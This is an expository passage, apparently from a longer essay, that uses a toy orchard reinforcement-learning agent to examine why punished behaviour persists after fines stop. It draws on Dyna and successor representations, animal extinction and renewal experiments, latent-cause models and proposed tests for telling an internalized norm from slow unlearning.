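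The Local agent was walking towards the evidence, but a planner may never get near a change that makes things better somewhere else. Richard Sutton's *Dyna* architecture is a simple example. A Dyna agent learns a model and trains its cached values on experience that it replays or simulates between real acts. If a barrier closes its usual path through a maze, it wanders until it finds another. But it may never discover a shortcut that opens while the usual path stays clear, because its model still has a wall there. More planning with that model only makes the agent less likely to look. The end of a fine is like the shortcut, because the agent's usual behaviour still works as well as before.

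A common remedy adds a bonus of κ√τ to the modelled reward of an act, where τ is the time since the agent last tried it and κ is a small constant. With κ = 0.1, the bonus reaches 1 after 100 visits and cancels the −1 for taking fruit, so the agent takes a fruit soon afterwards. The bonus is a crude substitute for a belief that enforcement may have ended.

Even a planner that encounters evidence of a change can fail to use it. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, two programs that learn neural-network models of their surroundings, and found that they adapted poorly to changes affecting only part of the environment. Earlier work had found the same for MuZero, another planning program.

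Old data was a large part of the problem, as it was for the orchard agent that kept replaying its fines. The usual replay store discards its oldest experience first. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) describes a store that instead discards old experience from the part of the environment that new experience comes from. When the reward at one target changed in simulated reaching tasks, PlaNet and DreamerV2 came close to the best possible performance with this store but failed to adapt with the usual one. In the orchard, such a store would drop the records of fined takings as unfined ones arrived and keep everything else.

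The agent in *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) monitors its model's prediction errors, and when they indicate a change, it discards some of its old experience so that the model can fit the new conditions. But an agent that avoids the fruit makes no prediction error when the punishment stops, so it doesn't detect the change.

### Between cached values and planning

An agent may also know about a change in one place and be unable to use it in another. For example, the orchard might have a gate that leads to the tree, where the agent takes a fruit worth 1. The only path onward passes the warden's hut, where the agent receives a penalty of 2. At the gate, the agent decides whether to go in.

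A learner with a *successor representation* stores two things separately: how often it expects to visit each later place, and what each place is worth. In Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, the value of a state s is

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) w(s′)

Here M(s, s′) is the expected number of future visits to s′, with later visits counting for less, and w(s′) is the reward there. Without that discount, entering the gate leads to one visit to the tree and one to the hut, so it is worth 1 − 2 = −1.

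Suppose the agent passes the hut for another reason and learns that the fine is now 0. It changes w for the hut, and the value of entering becomes +1 immediately, but a cached value at the gate would still be −1.

But suppose the fine remains and a new path from the tree avoids the hut. The agent is started at the tree and learns the new path from there. This corrects its visit counts for the tree, but its counts for the gate still include the hut, so it still values entering at −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent would have to enter through the gate seven times to correct this.

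Russek and colleagues simulated both kinds of change in mazes. An agent using the successor representation adapted to a new reward but could not adapt to a new barrier under any settings. They then tried a version that stores single steps and recalculates the visit counts before each choice. This agent adapted to the barrier, but it predicted its future route from its past behaviour, so when they put a larger reward in a part of the maze it had learned to turn away from, it kept heading for the smaller one.

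This could be a serious limitation for a punished agent. Suppose the agent has often gone through the gate and walked past the tree without taking anything, and then learns that the fines have stopped. If somebody put it beside the tree, it would take a fruit. But at the gate it still predicts, based on its past obedience, that it will walk past the tree, so it expects to gain nothing by going in.

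Replay can remove this limitation too. Russek and colleagues' last version, SR-Dyna, replays stored steps between choices, on the assumption that it will make the best choice at each step under its current reward estimates. After 10,000 replayed samples, it headed for the larger reward. With too little replay, SR-Dyna did no better than the basic successor representation, and ordinary Dyna did no better than a model-free learner.

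| What the agent uses at the gate | The fine drops to 0 | A new path avoids the hut | The agent must change its own later choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached values, or Dyna with too little replay | not absorbed | not absorbed | not absorbed |
| Successor representation, or SR-Dyna with too little replay | absorbed | not absorbed | not absorbed |
| Visit counts recalculated from single steps | absorbed | absorbed | not absorbed |
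| Full planning, or either Dyna with enough replay | absorbed | absorbed | absorbed |

People seem to use a mixture of full planning and a successor representation. In one experiment, 58 volunteers learned that each of two starting pictures led through a second picture to a reward. The researchers then swapped either the rewards or the links between pictures, and showed the volunteers only the later parts of the sequences. When asked again which starting picture they preferred, people adjusted to both changes, but more to the swapped rewards. A full planner would have adjusted equally to both, and a pure successor representation would not have adjusted to the swapped links. In a second experiment, people also adjusted less when the change required them to revise their own later choice.

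*Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* (Kahn, Bassett and Daw, 2025) points out that researchers have mostly assumed, without testing it, that people learn such representations one step at a time, as the simulated agents do. Learning over several steps at once would take fewer trips through the gate.

There is some evidence that replay helps people replan. Momennejad, Otto and colleagues (2018), in *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, scanned the brains of 24 people who played a thief looking for the most money in a building. After the players learned the best route, the researchers changed the amounts at the second stage and let the players explore only that stage. The players then returned to the start and chose without feedback. Those whose brain activity during rest breaks showed more replay were more likely to switch to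 the new best route. Stronger brain responses to surprising rewards predicted more replay.

This is a correlation in a small group, and *The roles of online and offline replay in planning* notes an apparent discrepancy with its own results. People in that study had to change plans from one trial to the next, whereas the players in the earlier experiments had several minutes. Replay may be too slow to change plans between trials but fast enough to change them over several minutes.

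In all these tests, the experimenters made sure that the person or program encountered the change somewhere. Nobody does this for the agent in the orchard, so if surprise triggers replay, little will trigger it in that agent.

### Why an unpunished lapse should count

An agent that slips now and then does get evidence. The argument of Moutoussis and colleagues that its avoidance must then fade has four steps:

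1. Avoidance is imperfect, so there are occasions on which the agent does nothing to protect itself.
2. The situation is in fact safe, so no harm follows on those occasions.
3. Each time, the agent learns that the situation is somewhat safer than it had thought.
4. Avoidance that depends on the belief in danger must therefore decrease.

The occasions on which the agent does protect itself can't reverse this, because at worst they provide no evidence either way.

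The third step needs a proof. Let b be the agent's probability, before the lapse, that the situation is benign, and let h be the probability of escaping harm even if the danger is real. A benign situation never produces the harm, so after an unpunished lapse the probability becomes

b / (b + h(1 − b))

If a real danger would sometimes strike, h is less than 1, and if the agent is not already certain either way, b lies between 0 and 1. The denominator is then less than 1, so the new probability is higher than b. For example, if a real danger would strike half the time, each unpunished lapse doubles the odds that the situation is benign.

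This proves the direction of the change but not its speed. The planner that assumes the odds are fixed follows the formula exactly, and its estimate of the chance of a fine falls each time it takes a fruit without being fined. Even after a hundred such fruits, though, it would still leave the next one. So the fourth step holds only in the long run for an agent that always picks the act with the higher value, but sooner for an agent whose choices shift gradually with its beliefs.

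The first step fails if the agent never slips, but the third can fail even if it slips often. Moutoussis and colleagues suggest that an anxious person may concentrate so much on the threat that they discount the benign explanation before they apply the evidence. If they discount it to zero, it stays at zero however many slips go unpunished. Partial discounting can also prevent learning. If a real danger would strike half the time, a safe outing doubles the odds of the benign explanation, so a person who halves those odds before each update ends up where they started. If they cut the odds to a quarter, each safe outing leaves them more convinced of the danger, which could explain how a fear grows without any new harm.

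The formula applies to any agent that holds beliefs about danger, whether or not it plans. Planning determines only how quickly a changed belief affects behaviour, which takes a single visit in the orchard. The belief itself can change after one visit, after many, or never, depending on whether the agent thinks enforcement can end and whether it ever sees a fruit taken without a fine.

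## Why extinction does not erase the training

Animals keep much of what extinction seems to remove, and the extinguished behaviour can return within a day. A learner that gradually goes back to the forbidden fruit has therefore not necessarily unlearned the fines. An agent that relies on a single cached value does unlearn them, because each unfined fruit overwrites a little of what they taught.

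Most of the evidence comes from experiments on fear. An experimenter pairs a tone with a shock until a rat freezes at the tone, then plays the tone alone until the freezing stops. *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* (2025) lists three circumstances in which the fear often returns: after time has passed (*spontaneous recovery*), when the animal leaves the place where extinction happened (*renewal*), and after another shock without the tone (*reinstatement*). A fourth sign that the old learning has survived is *rapid reacquisition*, in which the animal relearns the fear faster than it first learned it.

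Reinstatement can occur even when the new shock comes in a different place. In *Phosphodiesterase 4 inhibition after retrieval switches the memory fate favoring extinction* (2023), rats learned to fear one box and then largely stopped freezing there during extinction. The next day they got a mild shock in a different box. A day later they froze more in the first box than they had at the end of extinction.

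In the orchard, the agent may go back to taking fruit during enforcement, as it did before there were fines. After enforcement ends and the agent has started taking fruit again, its restraint may return.

| | The forbidden act returns | The restraint returns |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous recovery | After a month away, the agent tries a fruit | After a month away, it leaves the fruit again |
| Renewal | It takes fruit in an orchard that never had fines | It learned in a second orchard that fruit is free, but leaves it in the first |
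| Reinstatement | A gift of fruit starts it taking fruit again | A fine for something else stops it taking fruit |
| Rapid reacquisition | When fines stop, it returns to fruit faster than it first learned to take it | When fines resume, it gives up fruit sooner than it did the first time |

### Punished acts in another room

Punished behaviour returns in another place. In *A comparison of renewal, spontaneous recovery, and reacquisition after punishment and extinction*, Broomer and Bouton (2022) trained rats to press a lever for food in one room, then moved them to a second room with different walls, floors and smells. There, 12 rats still earned food, but some of their presses also brought a brief shock. Eight others got neither food nor shocks. After four days, both groups had nearly stopped pressing. In a final test without food or shocks, both groups pressed more in the first room than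 in the second, and to the same degree.

Another 12 rats in the second room received shocks at the same moments as the punished rats, whatever they were doing. By the fourth day they were pressing as much as before the shocks began. So the punished rats had held back because pressing brought shock, not just because the room was frightening.

Time had a similar effect. When Broomer and Bouton kept everything in one room and left the rats in their home cages for a week, pressing recovered about equally after punishment and after extinction.

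Broomer and Bouton describe an earlier experiment that shows how specific renewal can be. In 2015, Bouton and Schepers trained rats to make one response in room A and punished it in room B, and did the reverse with a second response. Each response came back only in the room where the rats had learned it, although both rooms had the same history of shocks.

Renewal also occurs when the reward is a drug. *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* reviews studies in which rats learned to work for alcohol or cocaine in one room, then stopped in another room where working brought shocks. They started again when returned to the first room. Relapse after extinction looks similar, but the brain processes may differ. Temporarily silencing the basolateral amygdala, a region involved in fear and reward, reduced the return to cocaine seeking after extinction but increased it after punishment.

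Broomer and Bouton's last experiment most closely resembles the end of enforcement in the orchard. Pressing earned food again for the extinction group, and earned food without shocks for the punished group. The extinction group returned to pressing much faster than they had first learned it, but the seven punished rats were no faster than the first time. Broomer and Bouton suggest that the return of food was a change of context for the extinction group, whereas the punished rats had learned to hold back while food was available. Fruit is also available in the orchard throughout, so tasting it again may be a poor signal that the rules have changed.

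There is less direct evidence that restraint returns after extinction. In a 1979 experiment, Bouton and Bolles measured fear by how much a tone interrupted what rats were doing. The interruption returned when the rats went back to the room where the tone had come with shock, and also when they entered a third, unfamiliar room. This is a form of restraint, but the tone caused it, and the rats' actions had not brought on the shocks. A history of avoiding shocks doesn't seem to make fear more likely to return. López-Moraga and colleagues found that after new shocks, rats that had been able to avoid shocks held back from the lever no more than their yoked partners did, and in one experiment less.

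### Why one number is not enough

Suppose an agent has eaten so many unfined fruits that its cached value for taking fruit is back to +1. A month away does not change that value, and neither does a fine for some other act. If enforcement resumes, the agent needs seven fines to give up fruit, exactly as it did the first time. (If its value had only just risen above zero, one fine would be enough. Rapid relearning by itself may therefore mean only that extinction was incomplete.)

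Giving the agent a separate value for each orchard does not solve the problem. An agent fined in orchard A would then take fruit in orchard B from the start, so there would be no restraint in B to extinguish. Rats, however, carry their fear from the first room into the second, where it has to be extinguished.

An agent could instead add up two parts, one for the act and one for the place. This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard model of conditioning, with the place treated as one more signal. Suppose each error in the predicted fine changes both parts equally:

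1. Fines of 2 in orchard A raise the part for taking fruit to 1 and the part for A to 1.
2. In orchard B, whose part is still 0, the agent expects a fine of 1. Unfined fruits lower the part for fruit to 0.5 and the part for B to −0.5, so it comes to expect no fine.
3. Back in A, it expects a fine of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. Taking fruit seems to be worth −0.5, and it leaves the fruit.

*Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* takes this general approach. *A Neurally Constrained Computational Model of Context-Dependent Fear Extinction Recall and Relapse* (Rajagopal and Polk, 2024) also separates the signal from the place. In its model, a tone's link with shock is permanent, while extinction strengthens a link between the place and safety, and this second link fades with time. Fear therefore returns in other places and after a delay. The model also predicts that pairing the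 tone with a reward would prevent the return of fear better than playing the tone alone. If that is right, restraint in the orchard may be less likely to return than fear is, because each fruit taken without a fine is also a reward.

But in the experiment with two responses, the rats must have learned something about each combination of response and room. Both rooms had the same history, so if the effects of response and room simply added together, the room's effect would be the same in each, and neither response should have been more frequent in one room than in the other.

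### Sorting experience into situations

In 2007, David Redish and colleagues proposed that an animal learns values while also working out which situation it is in. If what it observes doesn't match any situation it knows, it starts a new one with its own values. A run of worse-than-expected outcomes makes this more likely. The old values survive extinction because the animal has stopped updating them, and they come back into use when it recognizes the old situation.

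Gershman, Blei and Niv (2010) point out two problems with this model in *Context, Learning, and Extinction*. It gives new situations a value of zero, so it can't explain why fear returns in an unfamiliar room. It also makes the learner unlikely to treat a situation as new when outcomes are better than expected. Yet animals that first hear a tone with no consequences, and later get food or shock after it, treat the two phases as separate if they happen in different places.

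The second problem matters for the orchard, where outcomes get worse when the fines begin and better when they end. Under Redish's rule, the agent would probably treat the start of enforcement as a new situation. When enforcement ends, it might recognize the situation from before the fines, but it would be unlikely to create another new one.

Gershman and colleagues replace this rule with probabilities. They assume that each experience comes from a hidden situation, which they call a *latent cause*. After t experiences, the probability that the next one comes from a given situation is, before the animal observes anything about it,

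P(known situation k) = Nₖ / (t + λ)

P(new situation) = λ / (t + λ)

Here Nₖ is the number of earlier experiences that the animal has assigned to situation k, and λ sets how readily it expects new situations. Gershman and colleagues used λ = 0.1. The animal then multiplies each probability by how well the situation predicts what it observes:

P(k | observation) ∝ P(k) × P(observation | k)

Suppose there are three orchards, and the agent has paid fines for 20 fruits in orchard A. It then takes a fruit in orchard B and pays nothing. If every possibility starts out equally likely, the old situation gives a probability of 1/22 to "no fine" and 1/23 to "orchard B". A new situation gives them 1/2 and 1/3. So the two scores are

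old: (20/20.1) × (1/22) × (1/23) ≈ 0.0020

new: (0.1/20.1) × (1/2) × (1/3) ≈ 0.0008

The old situation is still about 2.4 times as probable as a new one. After five unfined fruits in B, however, all five are about 20 times as likely to belong to one new situation as to the old one.

Suppose the agent has taken 50 unfined fruits in B and assigned them all to the new situation. We can calculate what it expects when it next enters each orchard:

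| Orchard | Probability of the old, fined situation | Expected chance of a fine | Value of taking fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, where it paid fines | 95% | 91% | −0.82 |
| B, where it did not | 2% | 4% | +0.93 |
| C, which is new | 47% | 47% | +0.06 |

The agent leaves the fruit in A but takes it in B, which is renewal. In C it is almost indifferent, so a slightly longer history of fines would make it leave the fruit there too. In Gershman and colleagues' simulation, which used the same numbers of training and extinction trials, fear also returned in both the original place and a new one.

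Keeping separate values for different situations can also explain reinstatement and rapid reacquisition. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues note that a shock can act as a signal as well as a punishment. After one fine, even for a different act, the agent may infer that it is back in the fined situation, where it already assigns a low value to taking fruit.

The model does worse when only the fines change. If the first unfined fruit comes in orchard A, the old situation is about 50 times as probable as a new one, and further unfined fruits increase that ratio. The agent averages the unfined fruits with the fined ones, so with these settings extinction overwrites the old estimate. But Broomer and Bouton's rats recovered after a week without changing rooms, which the formula can't explain because it ignores the passage of time.

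*Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain* (2024) describes a simulation with a related model that does account for delays. After 10 pairings of a signal with shock and 80 presentations of the signal alone, the simulated fear returned briefly following a pause. The first missing shock had produced such a large prediction error that the model created a new situation, which protected what it had learned about the old one from change.

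Studies of brain damage provide some evidence that extinction normally creates a separate memory. In one experiment, rats with damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory of places, showed impaired renewal, as Gershman and colleagues' model does when it can't start new situations. But two earlier studies that used other kinds of damage found normal renewal. The evidence from young rats is clearer. Those that learned and lost a fear before about 22 days of age showed no renewal, while those that learned it that early but lost it later did.

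If an abrupt change creates a new memory, a gradual one might alter the old memory instead. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* (2013) tested this in rats by gradually reducing how often a shock followed a tone, instead of stopping the shocks at once. Fear did not return in these rats after a delay or after new shocks, but it did in rats whose shocks had stopped abruptly and in rats whose shocks had become more frequent during extinction. *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2022) later presented a formal model of the result. A warden who wanted visitors to lose their restraint permanently might therefore do better to phase out the fines than to end them at once.

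### When only some offences bring a fine

Real enforcement rarely catches everyone. Suppose the warden catches a smaller share of takings but raises the fine, so that the average penalty is still 2. Suppose also that when enforcement ends, the agent thinks the fines are 20 times as likely to be still on as to have stopped. To reach even odds, it needs evidence that favours their having stopped by 20 to 1.

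| Chance of a fine | Size of the fine | Average value of taking fruit | Unfined takings for odds of 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 50% | 4 | −1 | 5 |
| 10% | 20 | −1 | 29 |

If every fruit taken used to bring a fine, a single unfined fruit shows the agent that enforcement has ended. If the chance of a fine was 50 per cent, each unfined fruit only doubles the odds that enforcement has ended, so the agent needs five to raise those odds at least 20-fold. If the chance was 10 per cent, each unfined fruit multiplies the odds by 1/0.9, so the agent needs 29. An agent that takes a fruit on one visit in 40 would need about 1,160 visits to take that many.

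A simple value learner does not make this distinction. Taking fruit is worth −1 on average in all three cases, so after a long enforcement the learner's average estimate is the same in each case and recovers along the same curve. Individual learners differ more when fines are rare and large. With a learning rate of 0.1, a fine of 20 lowers an estimate of −1 to −2.8, which takes 13 unfined fruits to become positive instead of seven. A learner that has not been fined for a while may already have a positive estimate.

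Psychologists call the greater persistence of behaviour after irregular outcomes the *partial-reinforcement extinction effect*. Most of the evidence concerns reward. An animal that got food for only some of its responses usually keeps responding longer after the food stops than one that got food every time. One explanation is that animals respond to the number of expected rewards that fail to arrive. The agent's inference is similar, since the number of expected fines that fail to arrive is 1, 2.5 and 2.9 in the three cases. *Avian Emotions* gives another explanation for closely spaced trials. An animal with irregular rewards has already learned to respond just after going without one, so extinction seems less of a change.

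The tendency to persist longer after intermittent reinforcement can also reverse. Lowe, Almér and colleagues (2017), in *Affective–associative two-process theory*, report that the effect appears most consistently when experimenters compare separate groups, and that results conflict when the same individual experiences both schedules. In one experiment, rats learned that one sound meant certain food and another meant food half the time, with a different lever for each. They persisted longer with the uncertain one. In another, people saw two colours that called for the same response, and persisted longer with the one that had always brought success. An agent that visits both a strict orchard and a lax one therefore might not stay restrained for longer in the lax one.

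There is less evidence with unpleasant outcomes, and it is mixed for the orchard example. *Inhibited Personality Temperaments Translated Through Enhanced Avoidance and Associative Learning Increase Vulnerability* reviews experiments in which people learned to blink at a signal before a puff of air to the eye. When the puff came on only some of the training trials, the blink took longer to extinguish. Since a blink protects the eye, the task is fairly close to active avoidance.

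However, intermittent punishment can make the punished act more persistent. *Incentive or Habit Learning in Amphibians?* describes rats that got food on every trial for running along an alley, and a shock on a random half of the trials. In extinction, they kept running longer than rats that had only ever had food. They had learned to keep going despite the shocks rather than to hold back. Broomer and Bouton's punished rats also got shocks for only some presses, but no group got a shock for every press. The rats' slow return to the lever therefore can't show whether intermittent punishment prolongs restraint more than constant punishment does.

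The latent-cause account suggests that intermittent fines involve a trade-off. An agent that is fined only some of the time expects some fruit to go unfined, so one unfined fruit gives it little reason to infer a new situation. It would take longer to notice that enforcement had ended, but the unfined fruits would alter the old memory, so the restraint might be less likely to return later.

### Forgetting and relearning in artificial networks

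Artificial networks can also lose and regain behaviour repeatedly. Speckmann and Eimer (2025), in *Task Scheduling & Forgetting in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy-gradient agent to cross a simple grid with obstacles until it succeeded 80 per cent of the time. They then trained it on an empty grid until its success rate on the first task fell to 10 per cent or less, and repeated the cycle. The agent relearned the crossing every time. In six of ten runs it took longer to forget the task as the cycles went on, while in the other four the pace of forgetting stayed fairly regular.

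In those six runs, repeated training made the skill harder to forget. But the agent forgot it because it was learning something else, not because crossing had stopped earning reward. The researchers also returned the agent to the crossing task each time, whereas SpireZero had to come across its abandoned card by chance.

Training on a related task could also bring back a lost skill. When the researchers alternated the empty grid with a door-unlocking task, the agent's performance rose and fell on a second task with a key and a door, even though they never trained it on that task. An agent might similarly resume a punished behaviour after practising a similar one.

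Whether anything survives extinction depends on how a network stores what it has learned. *Attention as Conditioning* (Qiao, 2025) compared two kinds of *transformer*, the type of network used in most language models. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to relate each item in its input to earlier ones. Standard attention keeps every earlier item, while *linear attention* compresses them into one table of fixed size. In a version of linear attention called DeltaNet, the network corrects the table by a fraction of each prediction error, just as the orchard agent corrects its cached value. All this learning happens within a single input, without changing the network's trained weights.

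Qiao proved that once a table of this kind has unlearned an association, later items that have nothing in common with it can't restore it. In direct calculations with the DeltaNet rule, presenting a cue without its outcome removed 97 per cent of the learned response, and almost none of it returned.

Qiao then tested renewal in small trained networks. The tests paired a cue with an outcome alongside one context marker, then presented the cue without the outcome alongside another marker, and finally brought back the first marker. With standard attention, the response to the cue rose by about 39 per cent in one-layer networks and 44 per cent in two-layer networks, beyond what adding the effects of the cue and the marker would produce. The earlier pairings were still in the input, so the network could use them again. Networks that correct a single table showed no renewal of this kind in 18 of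 21 cases.

The trained networks are a weaker test of erasure than the calculations, because DeltaNet hardly extinguished the response. A one-layer version lost only 14 per cent of the response after extinction trials, and 9 per cent even when unrelated pairs replaced those trials. Renewal occurred in only three cases, all from the runs with the strongest extinction.

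## Telling an internalized norm from slow unlearning

An agent that leaves the orchard's fruit alone long after the last fine may have an uncorrected cached value, a habit, or an outdated belief about the warden, or it may have internalized the rule. Its behaviour looks the same in all four cases, so an observer has to change something and see how the agent responds.

### Where a rule can sit

Morris and Cushman place theories of norm compliance within reinforcement learning, which lets them ask exactly which variable in a decision a norm changes. In the orchard there are four main candidates:

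1. The reward function. The agent subtracts an internal cost c whenever it breaks the rule, whether or not a fine follows.
2. A cached value. Past fines have left an estimate of about −1 for taking fruit.
3. A value-free habit. The agent has left the fruit so often that it does so again.
4. A belief. The agent's model still contains the fine.

Only the agent with the internal cost treats breaking the rule as bad in itself.

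*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) suggests that the avoidance could also be stored in the agent's memory of particular events. It defines a sanction as socially caused information that makes an act less likely once the agent has it in mind, rather than as an amount of reward or punishment. An agent might leave the fruit because it remembers a neighbour being scolded, even if it has never been fined itself. If so, deleting the memory should make the agent take the fruit again, which is easy to test on a program that stores its memories as text.

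### Rival definitions

*The interplay of social identity and norm psychology* notes that the sociologist John Finley Scott called internalization a metaphor because the word implies that something moves from outside the mind to inside it. Some definitions are almost as broad as the metaphor. *Innovation and continuity in socialization, internalization, and acculturation* defines internalization as outside beliefs, values and practices becoming part of a person's thoughts and actions, a definition that all four agents would meet.

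The psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci define internalization more strictly. In their definition, which Stanford University's *Internalization process* cites, a person assimilates an outside value or rule, to some degree, with values they already hold, and the behaviour then continues without constant monitoring. Research on children has stressed acceptance. *Beyond Cognition* (1994) describes an account in which whether children internalize a parent's values depends on how they perceive the parent's message and whether they accept it.

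Evolutionary theorists sometimes use "internalization" to mean conformity. In *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize* (2021), an agent with "conformist" internalization copies what most of its group does. It would start taking fruit once most of its neighbours did, so it has internalized following the majority rather than the rule about fruit. In *How we learn social norms*, a person can internalize a norm as a personal or moral value, as a majority norm, or as a default option.

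Sripada and Stich (2012), in *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*, hold that people treat complying with norms as an end in itself, which is close to having an internal penalty for violations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) contrasts this with instrumental motivation, where compliance disappears once the reward, punishment or social expectation behind it does. But instrumental compliance can outlast the punishment if the agent's estimates of it are out of date.

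### Seven fruits or no number of fruits

Suppose two agents learn cached values at a learning rate of 0.1 and have been through a long period of fines for taking fruit. Only one has internalized the norm, which subtracts 1.5 from its reward each time it takes a fruit. A fined fruit therefore gives a reward of 1 − 2 = −1 to the agent without the norm and 1 − 2 − 1.5 = −2.5 to the agent with it. When the fines stop, an experimenter makes both agents take fruit.

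| Unfined fruits taken | Value of taking, no norm | Value of taking, internal cost of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −2.5 |
| 7 | +0.04 | −1.46 |
| 20 | +0.76 | −0.74 |
| 50 | +0.99 | −0.51 |

Both agents unlearn the fines at the same speed. After seven unfined fruits, each agent's estimate has risen by 1.04, which is enough to make the agent without the norm prefer taking the fruit. The estimate of the agent with the norm levels off at 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so that agent will prefer to leave the fruit even after it has fully learned that the fines are over.

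The agent would still break the rule for a large enough gain. A fruit worth 2 would bring it +0.5, so it would take that fruit. Baum and colleagues argue that a rule held this way is not a proper norm, because a proper norm excludes the gain as a reason instead of outweighing it. A proper norm can still give way to other considerations, such as preventing serious harm. An agent that held one would refuse a fruit worth 100 to itself but might pick one for a starving stranger.

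This is a very demanding standard for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a diner who feels motivated to follow a norm of tipping 20 per cent but keeps the money. On its account, the diner's motivation to tip can still be intrinsic. The same can be true of an agent with an internal penalty that a sweet enough fruit outweighs.

A small internal penalty is harder to detect because it looks like slow learning. With c = 0.5, the value of taking starts at −1.5 and rises towards +0.5, so it becomes positive at the 14th unfined fruit instead of the seventh. An agent with no norm and a learning rate of 0.05 also needs 14 unfined fruits. To tell the two apart, the experimenter could let both finish learning, then offer smaller fruits worth 0.3. The slow learner will learn to take these too, but the agent with the norm will learn to leave them, because each is worth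 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 to it.

### Five tests

The table below gives the predicted preferences of pure versions of the four agents after 100 fines, with an internal cost of 1.5. The entries show each agent's preference after the test or, for the garden, on its early visits.

- Announcement: a source the agent trusts tells it that the fines have ended.
- Forced fruits: the experimenter makes the agent take 150 unfined fruits, then lets it choose.
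- Indifference: an insurer promises to pay all the agent's fines.
- New garden: the same rule covers a vegetable garden that the agent has never visited.
- Exploration: the agent makes 20 per cent of its choices at random for 2,000 visits, instead of 5 per cent.

| What keeps the agent from the fruit | Announcement | Forced fruits | Indifference | New garden | Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
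| Internal cost | leaves | leaves | leaves | leaves | leaves |
| Cached value | leaves | takes | leaves | takes | takes |
| Value-free habit | leaves | leaves | leaves | takes | leaves |
| Belief in fines | takes | takes | takes | leaves | takes |

The announcement and the insurer's promise, like outcome devaluation, give the agent no new experience of taking fruit, so only an agent that bases its choices on its beliefs about fines responds to them.

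Seven forced fruits correct the cached value. The agent that expects fines may need one, seven or 101, depending on how it models enforcement, so 150 is enough in every case. About 670 would be too many for the test, because they would also reverse the habit and make the agent with the habit look like the one with the cached value.

In the garden, the internal penalty applies as soon as the agent recognizes that the rule applies there. The cached-value learner has no estimates for vegetables, so it starts with 0 for both taking and leaving them. It takes one by chance, pays no fine, and goes on taking them. The habitual agent has no habit in the garden either, so its choice depends on its values, which also come to favour taking. The agent that believes in fines leaves the vegetables, provided it thinks the warden patrols the garden too.

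The prediction for the cached value assumes that the agent doesn't carry its estimate over from the orchard, but it may do so if the garden looks like the orchard. An experimenter can test for this with a second garden that looks just like the orchard but has a sign inviting visitors to pick what they like. An agent with the norm should pick there, while one that goes by resemblance should hold back.

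Extra exploration works like forcing the agent to take fruit, but more slowly, because the agent takes a fruit on only about one visit in ten. The cached value recovers after about 70 visits, and even a planner that assumes the odds of a fine never change recovers after about 1,010. The agent with the internal cost also takes fruit while it explores, but it stops taking it when the exploration ends. The habit persists because the agent still leaves the fruit on nine visits in ten.

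The forced fruits and the new garden together separate all four agents. The agent with the internal cost leaves both the fruit and the vegetables, and the agent with the cached value takes both. The habitual agent takes only the vegetables, and the agent that believes in fines takes only the fruit. The only other pair of tests that separates all four is the new garden with extra exploration. An announcement followed by forced fruits, for instance, doesn't distinguish a norm from a habit.

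The garden test has to come first because, after taking 150 fruits without a fine, the agent that believed in fines would probably conclude that fines had ended everywhere. It would then take the vegetables too and behave like the agent with the cached value. If the agents are programs, researchers can avoid this problem by running each test on a fresh copy of the same agent.

*Governance by Design* (2026) proposes related signs that an AI agent has internalized a norm. The agent should behave consistently across contexts, which is what the garden tests. It should also resist manipulation that contradicts the norm, and respond differently to social pressure that appeals to norms than to arbitrary pressure. Resistance alone is weak evidence, because argument doesn't change a cached value or a habit either.

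### A cached value that nobody corrects

If an agent never explores and nobody forces it to take a fruit, its cached value will keep it from the fruit permanently. There is a case for calling this a norm. *Action, Outcome, and Value* (Cushman, 2013) bases a theory of morality on the contrast between model-free and model-based learning. Model-free learning attaches value to the act itself, so a person can feel that lying is wrong without working out what a particular lie would lead to.

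An owner who only wants the fruit to stay on the trees would see no difference between the cached-value learner and a planner with an internal penalty, as long as nothing changes. But the learner's restraint never extended to the garden, and it would end after seven accidental fruits. It can also be stricter than a norm. If a new variety of fruit is worth 3 and a sign shows this, a planner with an internal penalty of 1.5 will take one for a net gain of 1.5. The cached-value learner can't use the sign, so it keeps leaving the fruit.

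Punishing others for violations is further evidence that an agent has internalized a norm. In Sripada and Stich's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, an internalized norm also motivates people to punish those who break it. An agent that only has a low value estimate for taking fruit has no reason to object when a neighbour takes some. But an agent that doesn't punish others may still have internalized the norm, since it could have an internal penalty for its own violations and not care about anyone else's.

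If Cushman is right, some of what people experience as conscience may be cached value, and enough harmless practice should weaken it. The forced-fruit test could in principle produce this uncomfortable finding.

### Norms that wear away

The table assumes that the internal cost stays the same, and it may not. Alger, Gavrilets and Durkee (2024), in *Proximate and ultimate drivers of norms and norm change*, subtract several penalties from an act's material payoff. Separate terms cover peer disapproval, departing from what peers do and disobeying an authority. The penalty for going against one's own norm is

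A₁(x − y)²

Here x is the act, y is the act the person considers right, and A₁ is how much the difference between x and y matters. Taking fruit is x = 1 and leaving it is x = 0. If A₁ = 1.5 and y = 0, taking fruit has an internal penalty of 1.5 and leaving it has none.

Alger and colleagues keep A₁ fixed but allow y to change. *Modelling social norms* gives an equation for the change after each act:

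y ← y + α₁(x − y) + β₁(X − y) + γ₁(G − y)

X is the average action of the person's peers, and G is the action an authority promotes. The personal norm therefore drifts towards what the person does, what their peers do and what the authority promotes.

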